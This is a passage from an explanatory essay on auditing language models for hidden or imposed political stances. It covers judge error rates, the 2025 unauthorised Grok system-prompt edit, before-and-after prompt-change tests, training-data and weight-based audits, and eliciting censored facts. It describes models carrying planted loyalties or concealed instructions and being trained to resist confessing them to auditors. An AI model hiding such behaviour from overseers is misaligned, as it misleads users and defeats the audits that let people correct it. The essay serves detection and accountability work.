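As with a language gap, the starting odds matter. If an employee's complaint had already raised the probability of tampering to 20 percent, the same flag would raise it to 43 percent. An audit like this is therefore much more useful for following up a suspicion than for screening every model on the market. Nobody knows the rate of secret tampering, but it is presumably far lower than the rate of imposed stances in general, since some governments openly require models to take certain stances.

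Srivastav and colleagues measured error rates for detecting manipulation in single replies, not in whole models. They produced replies with and without ten kinds of manipulation, one of them political, and asked other language models to judge them. When the researchers described the kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12 percent of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones. Without that description, it missed 20 percent and wrongly flagged 19 percent. Also without the description, Claude Opus 4 missed 2 percent and wrongly flagged 66 percent, while OpenAI's o3 missed 52 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent.

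Half of the test replies were manipulative. If only 1 in 100 were, about 4 percent of the replies that GPT-4.1 flagged without a description would be manipulative. An auditor can collect many replies from one model, which helps if the errors are independent but not if the judge keeps flagging the same harmless phrase as propaganda.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

One real case of tampering became public without an audit. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and said it directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the change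 bypassed its review process for prompts.

xAI's statement did not name the topic, but users had already seen it. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. xAI reversed the change and promised new checks on its staff. It did not disclose what happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

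By xAI's account, this was covert value tampering, because someone bypassed the colleagues who should have reviewed the change. It was easy to detect because an untouched chatbot almost never answers a baseball question with South African politics. Even if tampering is rare, a few such replies were overwhelming evidence of it. An instruction that only slanted Grok's answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. Comparing answers across languages would probably not have exposed such an instruction, because a system prompt normally applies in every language.

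xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) notes. Two clumsy cases at one company say little about how often anyone tampers successfully.

### What earlier versions add

An auditor who had saved Grok's answers from 13 May could have compared them with those from the next day. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested this approach by planting religious and political views in system prompts. They asked a model the same open questions before and after the change, and used a program to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the lists in the before and after batches and measured how similar the two averages were. They then repeatedly shuffled the replies to each question between the batches, and flagged a change if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produced averages as far apart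 as the real ones.

In the political test, the prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory and let the theory influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general. With GPT-4o, the method caught all 62 planted changes and raised one false alarm in 38 comparisons without a change. Across all models and tests, it caught 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons without a change.

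These rates are much better than AuditBench's, but the task was easier. The harmless comparisons used identical prompts, so the false-alarm rate reflects only random variation in the replies. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can set off the test. Companies often edit their prompts and update their models, and this method would flag many of those changes.

The comparison also requires answers from before the tampering, so it can't work if the first public version already had the hidden stance. But with those earlier answers, the method can detect a stance that someone added equally in every language, which a search for gaps between languages can't. The auditor also learns when the answers changed, and can ask the company a much narrower question.

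xAI has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An auditor could also give the posted prompt to the same model through xAI's programming interface and check whether its replies match the public bot's. Kröger and Barkett borrowed their statistical test from research on this kind of problem, checking whether a service is using a particular known prompt. Differences in search results or model version could cause a mismatch even if the prompts were the same.

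### What training records add

Outsiders can tell from a model's answers that it changed on a certain day, but they may need the company's records to learn who changed what. In the Grok case, outsiders could see the strange replies, but it was xAI's own investigation that found when the edit was made and that it had evaded review.

Checking a model's training data can reveal a hidden position that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger found that question-and-answer audits missed a narrow planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it favoured, and often missed it even when the auditor did. Checking the training data worked better. Comparisons across languages have the same weakness as other question-and-answer audits, because they cover only the subjects the auditor chooses. Someone reading the training examples may come across a favoured politician the auditor hadn't thought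 to ask about.

Records can also help show directly whether someone imposed a position. Suppose a model praises a government in Chinese and its training data include a few hundred preference pairs on that government. The auditor still has to find out why the pairs were collected, since a contractor may have collected them without instructions from anyone, but now knows which people to ask.

### What weights add

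Searching inside a model for a hidden stance requires access to its weights and has had mixed results. In AuditBench, five tools that read or altered the model's internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On the models with stronger training against confession, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. A more capable agent might use these tools better.

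*Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since beaten all the earlier tools on AuditBench by training models to report the behaviours they have learned. The benchmark still can't measure how often a harmless model would report a behaviour it doesn't have.

Comparing models' internals can reveal subjects that the auditor had not listed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 without specifying what to look for. Besides the general feature for agreement with the Chinese government, it found narrower ones in Qwen for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. It also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and strengthening it made Llama's answers more favourable to the United States. Meta had no obvious mandate to put that feature there, so finding a political feature doesn't show that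 anyone imposed it.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for the point at which its answers in two languages diverge. Frank found that changing the language of a prompt changed what models wrote but not whether they internally detected the sensitive topic, so a refusal in Chinese is unlikely to mean that the model failed to detect it. The difference comes from what the model has learned to do after detecting the topic, whether from examples that a developer chose or from ordinary text.

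Training a copy gives clearer evidence when the dispute is about facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested real Chinese models rather than models with planted behaviours, which they worried might be unrealistically easy to detect. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. Over ten answers to each question, a small Qwen3 model gave 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it gave 73 percent.

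If a model states facts that its honesty training could not have taught it, it must have known them already. An auditor could use this test on a case like the Chinese model that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. If honesty training brought out the correct biography, a gap in the model's original training text could not explain the false one. If it didn't, the model may never have learned who he was, or the method may have failed, since no technique in the study removed every falsehood.

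An auditor can do some of this without access to the weights. Casademunt and colleagues also placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before each sensitive one, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, became considerably more accurate. But these methods recover facts, and a model has no correct opinion on Taiwan's status for an auditor to recover. If further training changes the model's answer, the auditor still can't tell whether the old answer was imposed or the new one is a product of the training.
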